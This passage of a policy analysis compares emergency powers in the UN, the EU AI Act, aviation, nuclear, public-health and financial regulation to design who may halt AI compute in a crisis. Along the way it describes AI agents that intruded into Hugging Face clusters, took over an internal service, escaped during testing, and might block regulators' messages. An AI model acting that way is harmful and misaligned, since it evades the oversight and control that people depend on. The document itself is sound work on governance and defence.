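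When *q* is zero, a meeting cannot produce a halt, however serious the danger. Permanent members of the Security Council still veto resolutions often enough to make this a practical problem. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that recent vetoes have defeated several resolutions for a ceasefire in Gaza and efforts to end the war that followed US and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026. China and Russia then vetoed a US-backed panel of experts on sanctions against Iran.

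A council for AI compute could have the same weakness. If the United States and China could each block a vote on the Executive Council that Scher and colleagues propose, the country whose company had caused an emergency could prevent a halt. An officer with the power to order a provisional halt could still stop the chips. But if the halt needed the council's approval to continue beyond the provisional period, the same country could end it by withholding its vote.

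### The UN Emergency Platform

In 2021 Guterres proposed a broader power to convene, covering crises that affect many countries and sectors at once. The United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023) proposes that the General Assembly give the Secretary-General "standing authority to convene and operationalize automatically" an Emergency Platform. This would be a set of procedures for bringing together governments, UN agencies, international lenders, companies and experts. Possible triggers include pandemics, destructive activity in cyberspace and unforeseen events. An attack by AI agents could qualify if it affected enough countries and sectors.

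Despite the word "automatically", the Secretary-General would decide when to use the platform, after consulting the president of the General Assembly, affected governments and the relevant agencies. The Secretary-General would consider how severe, widespread and complex the crisis was, and whether existing arrangements could handle it. The proposal has no numerical thresholds for these. Once convened, the platform would run for a finite period, which the Secretary-General could extend. The General Assembly would receive regular reports but would not have to approve an extension.

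The platform was meant to coordinate the response and secure commitments of money, help or policy changes, but it would not have allowed the Secretary-General to order anything. The proposal also promised full respect for states' sovereignty. Even so, member states did not grant the standing authority, and *The Pact for the Future* (United Nations, 2024), the text they agreed on, does not create a platform. In it, they recognized the Secretary-General's role in convening them during crises, but asked the Secretary-General only to "consider approaches" to a stronger response, "within existing authorities" and in consultation with them.

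The follow-up has been modest. The UN's progress page on the pledge, *Action 54(a)*, lists an internal task team and a short paper as complete by mid-2025, with consultations planned for the end of that year. Governments that would not give the Secretary-General standing authority to convene a crisis forum seem unlikely to let the same office switch off data centres. A specialized body with fewer members and a narrower mandate might have a better chance, but it would have to persuade the states that host the chips.

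### Qualified alerts under the EU AI Act

*Article 90* of the EU's AI Act gives a panel of scientists a formal power to warn the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The panel may issue this warning, called a *qualified alert*, if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and the panel's reasons and give a contact at the company behind the model.

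An alert requires suspicion, which is a low standard of evidence, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that a simple majority of the panel must support it. All 60 seats are filled, so if the rule counts every member, 31 must agree. A third of the members can authorize a request for the Commission to seek information from a company, but the AI Office may refuse the request.

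After an alert, the Commission "may" use its powers to investigate once it has informed the board of member states' representatives, but it does not have to. The president of the Security Council, by contrast, has to call a meeting when the Secretary-General invokes Article 99. The Commission's powers include demanding documents, evaluating the model and requesting that its provider take measures. An alert can therefore lead to a model's removal from the EU market, but it does not stop the model in the meantime.

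Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to use these alerts to monitor AI models during the year before its full enforcement powers began in August 2026. But it did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, ten months into that year. The Hugging Face intrusion followed in July. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, on 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, 80 days after OpenAI had publicly acknowledged its agents' role in the intrusion.

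The panel has since helped write questions for the Commission's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (25 November 2026) describes this work but mentions no qualified alert. The lack of a recorded alert is not necessarily a failure, because the incidents were already public and the Commission could investigate without one. An alert is more useful when the panel is first to notice a danger. Even then, its legal reach may be uncertain, since Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

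An international version may begin with monitoring. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU has backed an initiative by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Such a body could warn governments, but it would need a rule like the Security Council's Rule 3 to require them to meet.

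## One official or a standing committee

If a vote could come too late and a warning would not be enough, the full body has to choose who may order a halt without waiting for it to meet. An emergency officer can act as soon as he or she is convinced that a halt is needed. A standing committee takes longer because its members have to meet and agree, but one member's mistake cannot cause a halt. Regulators of aviation, nuclear power, public health and securities have made different choices.

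### Speed depends on who is on duty

On 11 September 2001 one official, without waiting for a vote, ordered every aircraft over the United States to land at the nearest airport. The official, Ben Sliney, was on his first day as national operations manager at the Federal Aviation Administration's command centre in Virginia. According to the 9/11 Commission's final report, he gave the order after the centre learned from the news at 9.42 a.m. that an aircraft had hit the Pentagon. Nobody had given such an order before. About 4,500 aircraft landed without incident.

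Sliney could do this because his post put him in the room where reports arrived, and controllers could pass his order to pilots by radio. The Commission also reports that at 9.49 the command centre told FAA headquarters that somebody would soon have to decide whether to send military aircraft after United Airlines Flight 93, which hijackers had seized. An official at headquarters answered that everybody had just left the room. Headquarters had still not asked the military for help when the flight crashed at 10.03.

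The landing order is weaker evidence that acting early prevents harm. Hijackers had already crashed three aircraft when Sliney gave the order, and the hijackers of the fourth ignored it. It could only guard against further attacks, and none came. An order to halt AI compute would likewise not stop operators who ignored it.

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, the emergency powers of the five-member US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) passed to its chairman. In messages reprinted in the U.S. Code (1980), President Jimmy Carter told Congress that the Commission as a whole "cannot deal expeditiously with emergencies" or speak to the public with one voice. The law at the time barred the commissioners from delegating their emergency authority to one member. Carter's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* (U.S. Statutes at Large, 1980) transferred to the chairman all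 of the Commission's functions in an emergency at a licensed facility, including declaring the emergency, issuing orders and deciding specific policies. The NRC's regulations, reprinted by FindLaw, still give the chairman "ultimate authority" in such an emergency.

Carter relied on three studies of how the commissioners managed the agency from day to day, one of which found that five commissioners shared responsibility equally and no manager had real authority. The studies are therefore better evidence about staff who lack direction than about slow votes. Carter's messages do not estimate how much time the commissioners had lost by deciding together. In *Reorganization Plan No 1 of 1980*, GAO, Congress's auditor, wanted a stronger chairman for daily operations but thought a commission was better for deciding policy.

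The 1980 plan keeps some of that group judgement by having the commissioners exercise it before an emergency. The chairman must follow the Commission's policy guidelines during an emergency, and Carter expected the commissioners to approve contingency plans in advance. A full body for AI compute could likewise vote beforehand on which kinds of event justify which kinds of halt. The officer would then only have to judge whether the facts fit a plan, rather than invent a response.

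A committee's speed depends largely on whether its members answer the phone. If a committee of five needs three members to act, and each independently has a 60% chance of answering within an hour, at least three will answer in that time only 68% of the time. A single officer with the same chance of answering and no deputy would be available 60% of the time. Sliney was faster than a committee because he was at his desk. The NRC chairman can hand the emergency powers to another commissioner or to staff, which also helps ensure that someone is available. A standing committee could use deputies and duty rosters to keep its seats filled, but it would have to pay more salaries and give more people access to secrets.

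### How often each would be wrong

A committee's main advantage is that its members can correct one another. Suppose each member recognizes a real danger 90% of the time and mistakes a harmless event for one 5% of the time. Let *p* be the probability that one member votes to halt. If members judge independently, the probability that at least *k* of *n* vote to halt is the sum, from *i* = *k* to *n*, of C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* members from *n*.

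When the danger is real and three of five votes are needed, the chances of exactly three, four and five votes for a halt are 7.3%, 32.8% and 59.0%. The committee therefore has a 99.1% chance of ordering a halt, compared with 90% for one officer. For a harmless event, *p* is 0.05 and the committee's chance of ordering a halt is 0.12%, about a fortieth of the officer's 5%. The Marquis de Condorcet published the underlying theorem about majorities in 1785.

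The table compares this rule with four others. In the third column, each person has a 60% chance of answering within an hour, so the chance that a given person both answers and recognizes the danger is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. The last two columns show how many people must vote for a halt to start one and how many must withhold their votes to prevent one.

| Who can halt | Real dangers halted if everyone answers | Real dangers halted within an hour if each answers 60% of the time | False halts per harmless alarm if everyone answers | Votes to start a halt | Refusals to prevent one |
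|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One officer | 90% | 54% | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| Both of two | 81% | 29% | 0.25% | 2 | 1 |
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 90% | 14.3% | 1 | 3 |
| Any two of five | 99.95% | 86% | 2.3% | 2 | 4 |
| Any three of five | 99.1% | 57% | 0.12% | 3 | 3 |

Small differences in the false-halt rate matter because most alarms will probably be false. Suppose ten of every 1,000 alarms are real. One officer who always answers would order halts for nine of the real alarms and about 50 of the false ones, so roughly one halt in seven would be justified. A three-of-five committee would order about 11 halts, ten of them justified. After a few years, operators would have good reason to trust the committee's orders and to doubt the officer's.

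The committee keeps this advantage only if its members are easy to reach. If they are available 60% of the time, it halts 57% of real dangers within an hour, far fewer than an officer with a full-time roster. At about 84% availability, it halts 90%, as many as an officer who always answers, and still makes far fewer false halts. The choice between the two therefore depends partly on how much the full body will spend to keep people on call.

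False halts are most likely when any one of three bodies can order a halt alone. Each has a 5% chance of reacting to a harmless event, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. The same is true of Buterin's signature scheme if each body may withhold its signature on its own judgement. The accidental failures calculated earlier would add to this risk.

The weakest assumption in these figures is that committee members judge independently. They would usually read the same incident report, perhaps from the company whose system caused the alarm. Suppose that in half of all alarms the shared report leads all five to the same conclusion, and they are as accurate as one person, while in the other half they judge independently. The false-halt rate is then half of 5% plus half of 0.12%, or about 2.6%, which is about half the officer's rate. The committee also recognizes 94.6% of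 real dangers instead of 99.1%. In July, five outsiders with only OpenAI's summary might all have missed what the company's leaders missed.

The full body could recover some of the lost independence by giving members separate sources. One might have direct access to the developer's logs, another to reports from cloud providers, and a third to outside researchers. This takes time, and the three would still have to explain their evidence to each other.

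### When members disagree about more than the facts

At the World Health Organization (WHO), the Director-General decides whether an outbreak is an international emergency, normally after hearing from a committee of experts who only advise. The transcript of a WHO (2022) press conference shows that the committee split over mpox, then called monkeypox, at two meetings. In June 2022, 11 members opposed declaring an emergency and three supported it, and they agreed by consensus to advise against it. By the 21 July meeting, reported cases had risen from about 3,000 to more than 14,000. Nine members opposed a declaration and six supported it, and the committee could not agree on any advice. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency on 23 July.

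Tedros described himself as a tie-breaker, although the committee had split nine to six. Mike Ryan, who ran WHO's emergencies programme, argued that because the committee had reached no consensus, Tedros had not gone against it. The article *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency*, reposted by EATG, notes that no Director-General had declared an emergency without the committee's endorsement since the system began in 2005.

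If the committee's votes had been binding, the result would have depended on the threshold. A simple majority rule would have produced no declaration at either meeting. A threshold of three votes would have produced one in June, while a threshold of four, five or six would not have produced one until July. The full body would have to choose a threshold for AI halts before knowing which side was likely to be right.

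The committee's report, which WHO (2022) published the same day as the declaration, shows that members disagreed about consequences as well as evidence. Supporters expected a declaration to attract money and political attention. Opponents feared that it would increase stigma against gay and bisexual men and create unnecessary demand for vaccines. Opponents also thought the disease was not severe and saw early signs that cases were stabilizing in some countries.

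The formula above treats each vote as an answer to a factual question, so it does not capture that kind of disagreement. A committee member could be certain that an AI system was dangerous and still vote against a halt because hospitals depended on the same data centre. Adding members would reduce random errors but would not remove this difference. The full body could reduce the problem by deciding in advance how much harm from each kind of halt is acceptable and asking the committee only whether the danger was real.

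### Who answers for the decision

If one official holds the power, the public knows whom to hold responsible, provided it knows that the official used it. Accounts differ even on who gave the landing order of 2001. Transportation Secretary Norman Mineta testified in 2003 that he gave it at about 9.45, but the 9/11 Commission credited Sliney. The confusion did no harm because both men wanted the aircraft on the ground.

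Uncertainty about who was using which power caused more trouble at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami severely damaged the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant in Japan, and NRC chairman Gregory Jaczko led the agency's response. Critics alleged that he had assumed emergency powers over a plant the NRC did not regulate and had not kept the other commissioners fully informed.

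The dispute soon reached Congress. A report from Congressman Markey's office (2011) defended Jaczko, who had once worked for Markey. It cited NRC guidance that gave the chairman "sole discretion" to decide when to declare an emergency. A report by the House Oversight Committee (2011) emphasized that Congress and the White House had rejected having a single administrator run the agency.

According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2012), investigators concluded that Jaczko had not exceeded his authority. They found that Section 2 of the 1980 plan, which makes the chairman the agency's principal executive officer and spokesman, covered what he did. The special emergency powers are in a separate part, Section 3, and apply to facilities and materials that the NRC licenses or regulates. They also found that Jaczko had made no policy decisions on his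 own that affected American plants and had made reasonable efforts to keep his colleagues informed.

But Jaczko never declared whether he was using Section 3, and he did not answer clearly when investigators, a commissioner and members of Congress asked. The plan did not require a declaration. The investigators concluded that, without one, the commissioners could not be sure which powers he was using. This made it harder to hold him to his duties to keep them informed and give them a complete report afterwards. In *Statement of NRC Chairman Gregory B. Jaczko*, he responded that there had been no wrongdoing and that the report raised nothing new of substance.

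Congress added reporting requirements in December 2014. The law, printed alongside the U.S. Code's *Transitional provisions*, requires a chairman who starts to use the emergency powers to notify the other commissioners and four congressional committees within a day and explain why. The chairman must then report to those committees at least weekly and notify them within a day of giving up the powers. The law still sets no limit on how long the chairman may use the powers and does not require the commissioners to approve their use.

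It would take an AI emergency officer almost no effort to state in each order the legal power behind it, the hardware it covers and the exact time it took effect. The full body would then know when its time limit for voting began.

A committee can leave the public less sure whom to hold responsible. WHO published its mpox committee's arguments on both sides without attributing them to individual members. The nine-to-six split became public because a reporter asked Tedros for it. He told her that the committee only gives advice and that he was responsible for accepting or rejecting it. A committee that could itself halt AI compute might have no such person to question unless it recorded each member's vote. Publishing the votes would make members more answerable, but companies and governments would also learn which members to lobby before the next alarm.

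### Capture and outside pressure

If one officer can order a halt, an outsider has to influence only that person to force or prevent one. If the order needs three votes from a committee of five, the outsider would have to win over three members to do either. If it needs only two votes, forcing a halt would take two members and preventing one would take four. The two-vote rule suits a full body that worries more about companies blocking a necessary halt than about rivals causing a false one.

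The money at stake could justify a serious effort to pressure an official. In the earlier example, a week's halt cost one firm about $0.96 billion in revenue, many times what any official earns in a lifetime. Besides bribery, a company could offer a future job, or a government could threaten an official's family.

Having several members gives less protection when they depend on the same employer or government. Three officials whom one government can dismiss offer little more protection than one. Similarly, an international officer could hardly be American or Chinese without making the other country's government suspicious. The United States and China might both have to agree to each halt on the council that Scher and colleagues propose. If so, the figures for two independent judges suggest that they would miss 19% of real dangers, even if both answered immediately.

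Pressure can also come from inside the institution. The NRC Office of the Inspector General collected more than 15 examples of behaviour by Jaczko that discouraged open and collaborative work. Senior executives and commissioners said they saw his behaviour as bullying, meant to make them side with him against their own judgement. Everyone interviewed said they would still bring him a safety matter, but some officials avoided him and might have limited what they told him. An emergency officer who intimidates staff could therefore miss a danger that they have noticed.

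Jaczko also tried at times to control what his colleagues read. After a task force reported on the lessons of Fukushima, he had staff withdraw a paper containing their recommendations and resubmit it without the recommendations. The commissioners eventually obtained the information. The investigators found that the withdrawal broke no internal procedure. Carter, who had submitted the 1980 plan, said that a chairman should pass on staff recommendations unaltered and state any disagreement separately.

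If a committee reviews an officer's halt but the officer chooses what it sees, its members will tend to repeat the officer's mistakes, as in the calculation where a shared report misleads all five. The 1980 plan partly guards against this by letting NRC employees go directly to any commissioner when they believe that nobody is properly addressing a critical safety problem. Technical staff who advise an AI emergency officer would need the same right to contact the reviewing committee.

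Host governments can apply pressure through formal consultation. The amended International Health Regulations, reprinted in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), require the Director-General to consult the affected country before declaring an emergency. If the Director-General and the country cannot agree within 48 hours, the Director-General must follow the procedure involving the expert committee. The country can therefore delay a declaration but cannot veto it. That delay could be too long for an AI halt, given how fast the agents spread through Hugging Face. Consultation could also alert a developer, who might then move its models or delete its logs.

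### An officer first, then a committee

A full body can have both an officer's speed and a committee's accuracy by using them at different times. An officer could order a halt that would expire after a few hours unless a standing committee confirmed it. The committee's decision would hold until the full body votes.

A six-hour halt would cost the firm in the earlier example about $34 million in revenue. Of the 1,000 alarms discussed earlier, 990 are harmless. An officer who halted the firm in response to 5% of the harmless ones would cost it about $47 billion if every halt lasted a week, or about $1.7 billion if a committee ended each one after six hours. These figures assume that computing resumes promptly and leave out customers' losses.

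If the committee were free to order a halt when the officer did not, it could also catch real dangers the officer had missed. With every member available and judging independently, it would catch about 99% of them, though some hours later. In practice, members might hesitate to contradict a colleague. Once the officer has acted, they may also judge the officer's conduct instead of the danger.

WHO came close to this sequence during an Ebola outbreak in 2026. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* states that the Director-General declared an emergency on 17 May after consulting the affected countries, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. According to observers from the health network PHM (2026), he told delegates two days later that no Director-General had previously declared such an emergency before convening the expert committee. The committee was due to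 meet that day, and the recommendations from its first meeting are dated 22 May.

If Tedros had waited for the committee to meet, the declaration would have come at least two days later. The regulations allowed him to go first because the committee advises only on what countries should do when the Director-General and the affected countries agree that there is an emergency. The committee has continued to advise during the epidemic, and WHO (2026) updated its recommendations in November after another meeting. The case supports letting one official act first, but a mistaken declaration would not have shut down anyone's equipment, as a mistaken halt of AI compute would.

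### Rotating duty at the SEC

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is a closer model because its members can delegate binding powers to a colleague. Under its duty officer rule, which FindLaw reprints, one commissioner serving as duty officer may exercise nearly all of the Commission's functions when a matter is too urgent to schedule for a meeting. The duty officer judges the urgency but cannot make general rules. The functions include suspending trading in a security, which resembles a provisional halt because it stops an activity at short notice while regulators look into it.

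The procedure has five steps:

1. The Commission's chairman, or someone the chairman chooses, designates the duty officer. Where feasible, the post rotates weekly among the other commissioners.
2. The duty officer considers a staff recommendation and acts on it.
3. The duty officer reports the action to the Commission's secretary straight away.
4. The other commissioners receive the decision for affirmation, either in writing or at the earliest practicable meeting.
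5. Until they affirm it, any one commissioner can bring it before the whole Commission for review. A person harmed by a trading suspension is also entitled to seek review.

The action counts as the Commission's own until the Commission directs otherwise, so a slow review doesn't interrupt it. This protects an urgent decision but can also prolong a bad one, because "earliest practicable" is not a fixed date. Requiring only one vote for review partly offsets this risk, because a duty officer's allies cannot keep a doubtful action off the agenda if even one colleague objects.

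Leaving the chairman out of the rotation also means that the person who runs the agency is not normally the one who acts alone in an emergency, although the chairman still has a say in who does. This might have eased the dispute at the NRC, where the same man directed the staff, controlled the flow of papers and held the emergency powers.

Rotating the post among commissioners makes it harder to capture, since nobody holds it for long, but it also gives a company an opportunity to choose which commissioner handles its case. If four commissioners each serve one week in turn, a developer with an ambiguous incident could wait up to three weeks to report it to the most lenient of them. A strict deadline for reporting incidents would remove most of this opportunity.

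Handovers also create a risk that duty officers will miss a pattern across alerts. In the OpenAI case, 23 days passed between the first alert and the end of the tests, so at least four weekly duty officers would have held the post. One might have received the June alert and another the July report that agents had taken over an internal service, without either officer connecting the two. Permanent staff and a shared log of alerts would therefore be as important as the officer on duty.

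### Any two of several officers

A full body that does not trust anyone to act alone could appoint several emergency officers and require any two of them to agree to a halt. If there are five officers and each has a 60% chance of answering within an hour, the table shows that they would order a halt within the hour in 86% of real dangers, close to the 90% for a single officer who always answers. If all five are available, a harmless alarm leads to a false halt 2.3% of the time, less than half the single officer's rate.

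A rule that two officers must agree works only if the pool is larger than two. If there are only two officers and both must agree, they halt just 29% of real dangers within the hour at the same availability. A bigger pool also raises the false-halt rate, because an officer who wants a halt can keep calling colleagues until one agrees. The rate for any two of five is nine times that for both of two. The full body could limit such canvassing by sending all five officers the same alert at once and recording every refusal, so that later reviewers would know if three had refused before a second agreed.

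Two officers can also order a halt on evidence that would not persuade a majority of the committee. At WHO's meeting in July 2022, six of the 15 members favoured a declaration, which was short of a majority but three times the number a two-person rule requires. Such a rule is therefore better suited to halts of hours than of weeks, and continuing a halt should require more votes.

All of these arrangements need a rule for when the named people cannot act. Some bodies reduce the number of votes they require, as the US Federal Reserve can for certain emergency loans. An SEC succession rule (also on FindLaw) delegates authority automatically when commissioners are unavailable or incapacitated. An AI emergency could also cut off the responders. A system that gained the kind of access to a regulator's network that OpenAI's agents gained in July might read or block the messages that convene the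 committee. Officers would need a way to reach one another outside those networks, and operators would need to know in advance whose order to accept if they do not hear from the usual officer.

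## Conditions and second signatures: central bank emergency powers

Once a full body has chosen who may order a halt, it can limit that power by listing conditions for its use and requiring a second signature. US financial law does both in detail. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the country's central bank, can lend in a crisis to firms it doesn't normally serve. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can stop trading in a company's shares without a hearing.

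### What section 13(3) requires

Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets the Fed's Board of Governors, which has seven seats, authorize regional Reserve Banks to make emergency loans. Congress added it in 1932. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2020), a report by Congress's own researchers, the Fed did not use it to lend to non-bank firms between 1936 and 2008. The current text, which the Federal Reserve publishes, has five main requirements:

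1. At least five governors vote for the lending, in "unusual and exigent circumstances".
2. The Treasury Secretary approves the programme before the Board sets it up.
3. The programme is open to a broad class of borrowers and does not exist to rescue one company.
4. The Reserve Bank obtains adequate security for each loan, and evidence that the borrower cannot get enough credit from other banks.
5. The Board reports to two congressional committees within seven days, giving its reasons, the recipients, the amounts and the terms. It then updates them every 30 days while loans are outstanding.

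The Treasury's approval and the ban on single-company rescues date from the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, as does the present reporting rule.

No law defines "unusual and exigent". When the Fed drafted its rule on emergency lending in 2013, critics complained that it left the phrase vague, while supporters valued the flexibility. In practice, the limits come from who must agree to the loans and what the loans may be for. A full body that cannot describe future AI emergencies precisely could likewise leave the definition loose and require more people to agree that an emergency exists.

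### When governors cannot be reached

Because the law requires at least five votes, vacancies make the minimum harder to meet. If each governor has a 90% chance of being reachable, a full Board of seven can gather five votes 97% of the time, but a Board with two empty seats can do so only 59% of the time.

The U.S. Code provides two exceptions. If fewer than five governors hold office, all of them must vote in favour. If too few can be reached, as few as two may act, provided that every available governor takes part and agrees. They must also find unanimously that:

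- circumstances are unusual and exigent, and the borrower cannot get enough credit elsewhere;
- action is necessary to prevent or reduce serious harm to the economy or the financial system;
- they have tried every available means of contacting the others;
- the decision cannot wait until enough governors answer.

The Board must be able to demand repayment of the loan at any time. The governors who acted must also send their written findings to the absent governors and to the chairmen of the two congressional committees as soon as practicable. A committee for AI compute could follow the same principle by letting two members, if no others can be reached, order a halt that the others can end as soon as they return.

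The exception covers absent governors but not an absent Treasury Secretary, so the Fed would have to rely on the Treasury to have a deputy ready to sign.

The Board's other emergency arrangements do not lower the number of votes these loans need. The Federal Reserve's *Rules of Organization* (2017) let a majority of the governors in office form a quorum in an emergency, which allows the Board to meet but does not change the vote required for a loan. Under the eCFR's *Functions delegated to Board members or staff*, three governors can act on urgent business without a quorum if they are unanimous, but not where a statute requires more than three votes.

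### The Bear Stearns loans of March 2008

The exception mattered in the rescue of Bear Stearns, an investment bank that was running out of cash. Geithner (2008), then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told senators in *Actions by the New York Fed in Response to Liquidity Pressures* that he joined a conference call with the SEC and the Board on the evening of Thursday 13 March. The next day, the Federal Reserve (2008) announced that the Board had unanimously approved emergency financing.

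The Congressional Research Service links this loan to a vote by only four governors, one fewer than required, and attributes the shortfall to vacancies. Vacancies alone do not explain it, because five governors voted two days later. With two seats empty, one absence was enough to cause the shortfall.

The Federal Reserve's *Bear Stearns, JPMorgan Chase, and Maiden Lane LLC* reports that the loan was $12.9 billion, secured by assets worth $13.8 billion. The New York Fed received repayment on Monday morning, with nearly $4 million in interest.

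The larger decision came on Sunday. Minutes from the Federal Reserve (2008) show five governors meeting at 3.45 p.m., two by telephone. They had evidence that Bear Stearns would struggle to meet its payments the next business day. They authorized both a loan of up to $30 billion to help JPMorgan Chase buy the firm, and a new lending programme for other large securities dealers. The governors also discussed the Treasury's position, although the law did not yet require its consent.

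A small board can therefore decide overnight. That might still be too slow for some AI emergencies, since OpenAI's agents spread through several of Hugging Face's computer clusters in under 13 hours.

### What Congress changed

Lending under section 13(3) peaked at $710 billion in November 2008. The Congressional Research Service reports that borrowers repaid all of it with interest and that the Fed earned more than $30 billion. The strongest criticism was about who benefited. Besides its general programmes, the Fed had given tailored help to Bear Stearns, the insurer AIG, Citigroup and Bank of America.

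The Fed had also stretched the conditions. The law allowed it to make loans, so it created companies, lent them money and had them buy assets from Bear Stearns and AIG. It treated emergency help as temporary but routinely extended each programme until demand faded. Similarly, an emergency officer allowed to halt only single models could in effect halt a whole company by issuing a separate order against each of its models.

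Congress responded in 2008 by requiring a report within seven days on each use of section 13(3). In 2009 it let GAO, its auditor, examine help for individual companies, and in 2010 it extended those audits to every use of the section. GAO may check for favouritism and weak controls, but it may not judge whether a programme was good economic policy. An auditor of AI halts with the same restriction could establish whether an officer followed the rules, but not whether the halt did more good than harm.

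Dodd-Frank also lets Congress learn borrowers' names within days, while the public normally waits until a year after the programme ends. A similar delay could let a small group of legislators see the evidence for a halt before it is safe to publish details that might help an attacker. The halted company would immediately need to see enough of that evidence to contest the order.

The Fed's own rule went further than the statute in some respects. It requires each programme to have at least five eligible borrowers. According to a staff memo, the Federal Reserve (2015) limited each programme to an initial term of one year, with a review every six months. Renewal requires another Board vote and the Treasury Secretary's approval.

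Jeb Hensarling, who chaired the House committee that oversees the Fed, argued that Dodd-Frank had failed to rein in the power. The House twice passed bills to tighten it. Janet Yellen, then Fed chair, replied that such limits would essentially repeal the Fed's remaining ability to act in a crisis. Ben Bernanke, who led the Fed in 2008, accepted losing the power to rescue single companies because Dodd-Frank had also created another way to wind down a failing financial firm. That suggests an AI officer's powers should be narrowed only if someone else can deal with the cases the officer no longer can.

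### The Treasury's signature in 2020 and 2023

In March 2020 the Fed announced six emergency programmes in seven days as the pandemic disrupted markets. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury Secretary approved each one. The Treasury pledged $10 billion against losses on each of five programmes, or $50 billion in total. Congress then provided at least $454 billion to support the Fed's programmes, though the Congressional Research Service (2023) found that firms borrowed much less than the announced totals.

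The Treasury's consent was harder to get when the programmes came up for renewal. The Fed said publicly that it would prefer to keep the full set, but in November 2020 Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin declined to extend those that relied on the new money, and they expired at the end of the year. Congress then prohibited the Fed from reopening the programmes for corporate bonds, municipal debt and medium-sized businesses. The Congressional Research Service warned that the more emergency lending resembled government spending, the more it could affect the Fed's political independence.

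The Fed and the Treasury again approved emergency lending quickly in 2023. Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday 10 March after a run by depositors, and Signature Bank failed on Sunday. Within three days of the first failure, the Fed announced the Bank Term Funding Program, which offered banks loans of up to a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Term Funding Program (BTFP) and Other Federal Reserve Support* reports that the governors approved the program unanimously and that the Treasury Secretary also approved it. The Treasury pledged $25 billion against losses.

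The programme lent against bonds at face value, even where their market price had fallen, which made it generous to banks. Arseneau, Klee and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Federal Reserve's Response to the 2023 Banking Turmoil* that it worked as a backstop, although theirs is a Fed staff paper about the Fed's own programme. The Federal Reserve kept to its reporting duty and lists monthly reports to Congress up to April 2025.

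The speed of these approvals is encouraging, but the record would not include programmes that the Fed dropped because the Treasury would not sign, since those would never have been announced. Signing a loan that banks want is also easier than signing an order that shuts down a company.

### Acting between meetings

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US monetary policy, consists of the seven governors and five representatives of the Reserve Banks. The Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee Rules and Authorizations* (2026) allows members to vote by telephone or electronically when a meeting is not feasible. If they then meet before anyone has carried out the decision, it is void unless they ratify it at that meeting.

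The Federal Reserve's *FOMC Authorizations and Continuing Directives for Open Market Operations* (2025) let the chair, acting alone, "adjust somewhat" the Committee's policy between meetings in exceptional circumstances. The change must fit the Committee's most recent discussion, and the chair must consult members whenever feasible. "Somewhat" has no numerical limit, so the size of the change depends largely on the chair's judgement.

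The rules for trading foreign currencies are more exact. The full Committee must approve any simple purchase or sale that would bring the total since its last regular meeting above $5 billion. If there is no time to consult the Committee, a three-member subcommittee may decide. If there is no time to consult the subcommittee either, the chair may decide alone but must promptly report to it. An AI body could set a similar limit in chips or hours, so that an officer could stop one cluster for an afternoon alone but would need colleagues' approval to stop a hundred.

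The FOMC also lets a Reserve Bank buy and sell government debt on its own account if it cannot reach the Committee during a national security emergency. The Bank must first try to reach the chair, then the vice chair, then any available governor. The authority ends when communication returns and the Committee is working again. A similar rule would suit an AI emergency in which an attack had cut off a regional office from its headquarters. The Committee also orders small transactions to test that its systems work, and a halt authority could likewise test a halt on a few machines.

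### Trading suspensions and emergency orders

The SEC's powers are a closer model for a provisional halt because they apply to people who have not asked for help. During a trading suspension, for example, shareholders cannot sell even if they urgently need cash. Section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act gives the SEC three powers, and a single duty officer may be able to exercise some of them on its behalf.

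| Power | What the SEC must conclude | Longest duration | The President's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend trading in one security | The public interest and investor protection require it | 10 business days | None |
| Suspend all trading | The same | 90 calendar days | Must tell the SEC that he or she does not disapprove before it starts, and can end it later |
| Change or suspend market rules in an emergency | An emergency exists and the order is necessary | 10 business days, or 30 calendar days in total if the SEC finds that the emergency continues | Can end it |

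For the last of these powers, the law defines an emergency as a major disturbance or a substantial threat of one. Sudden and excessive price swings that threaten orderly markets are one example. The SEC must also consult the Treasury, the Fed and the futures regulator before suspending all trading, unless the emergency makes this impracticable.

Courts can review all these orders, but they judge the SEC on the information it had at the time. They cannot suspend an order until a panel of judges has held a hearing and found it unlawful or arbitrary. A company is therefore unlikely to get relief within ten days, so the time limit is its main protection.

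The SEC once evaded that limit by issuing one order after another. It suspended trading in Canadian Javelin, a company it suspected of misleading investors, for more than a year from November 1973. A second series of 37 orders ran from April 1975 to May 1976. Samuel Sloan, who owned 13 shares, challenged the practice. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the SEC could not renew a suspension on the same set of facts, even if it reconsidered the need every ten days. The Court called summary suspension "an awesome power". It was willing to assume, as the SEC had argued, that a new scheme could justify another suspension.

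"The same facts" would be hard to define for AI alarms. If investigators find a second copy of a dangerous model on day nine, an officer could call it a new event, while the developer would call it part of the old one. The full body would need to decide in advance whether such a discovery restarts the halt's time limit.

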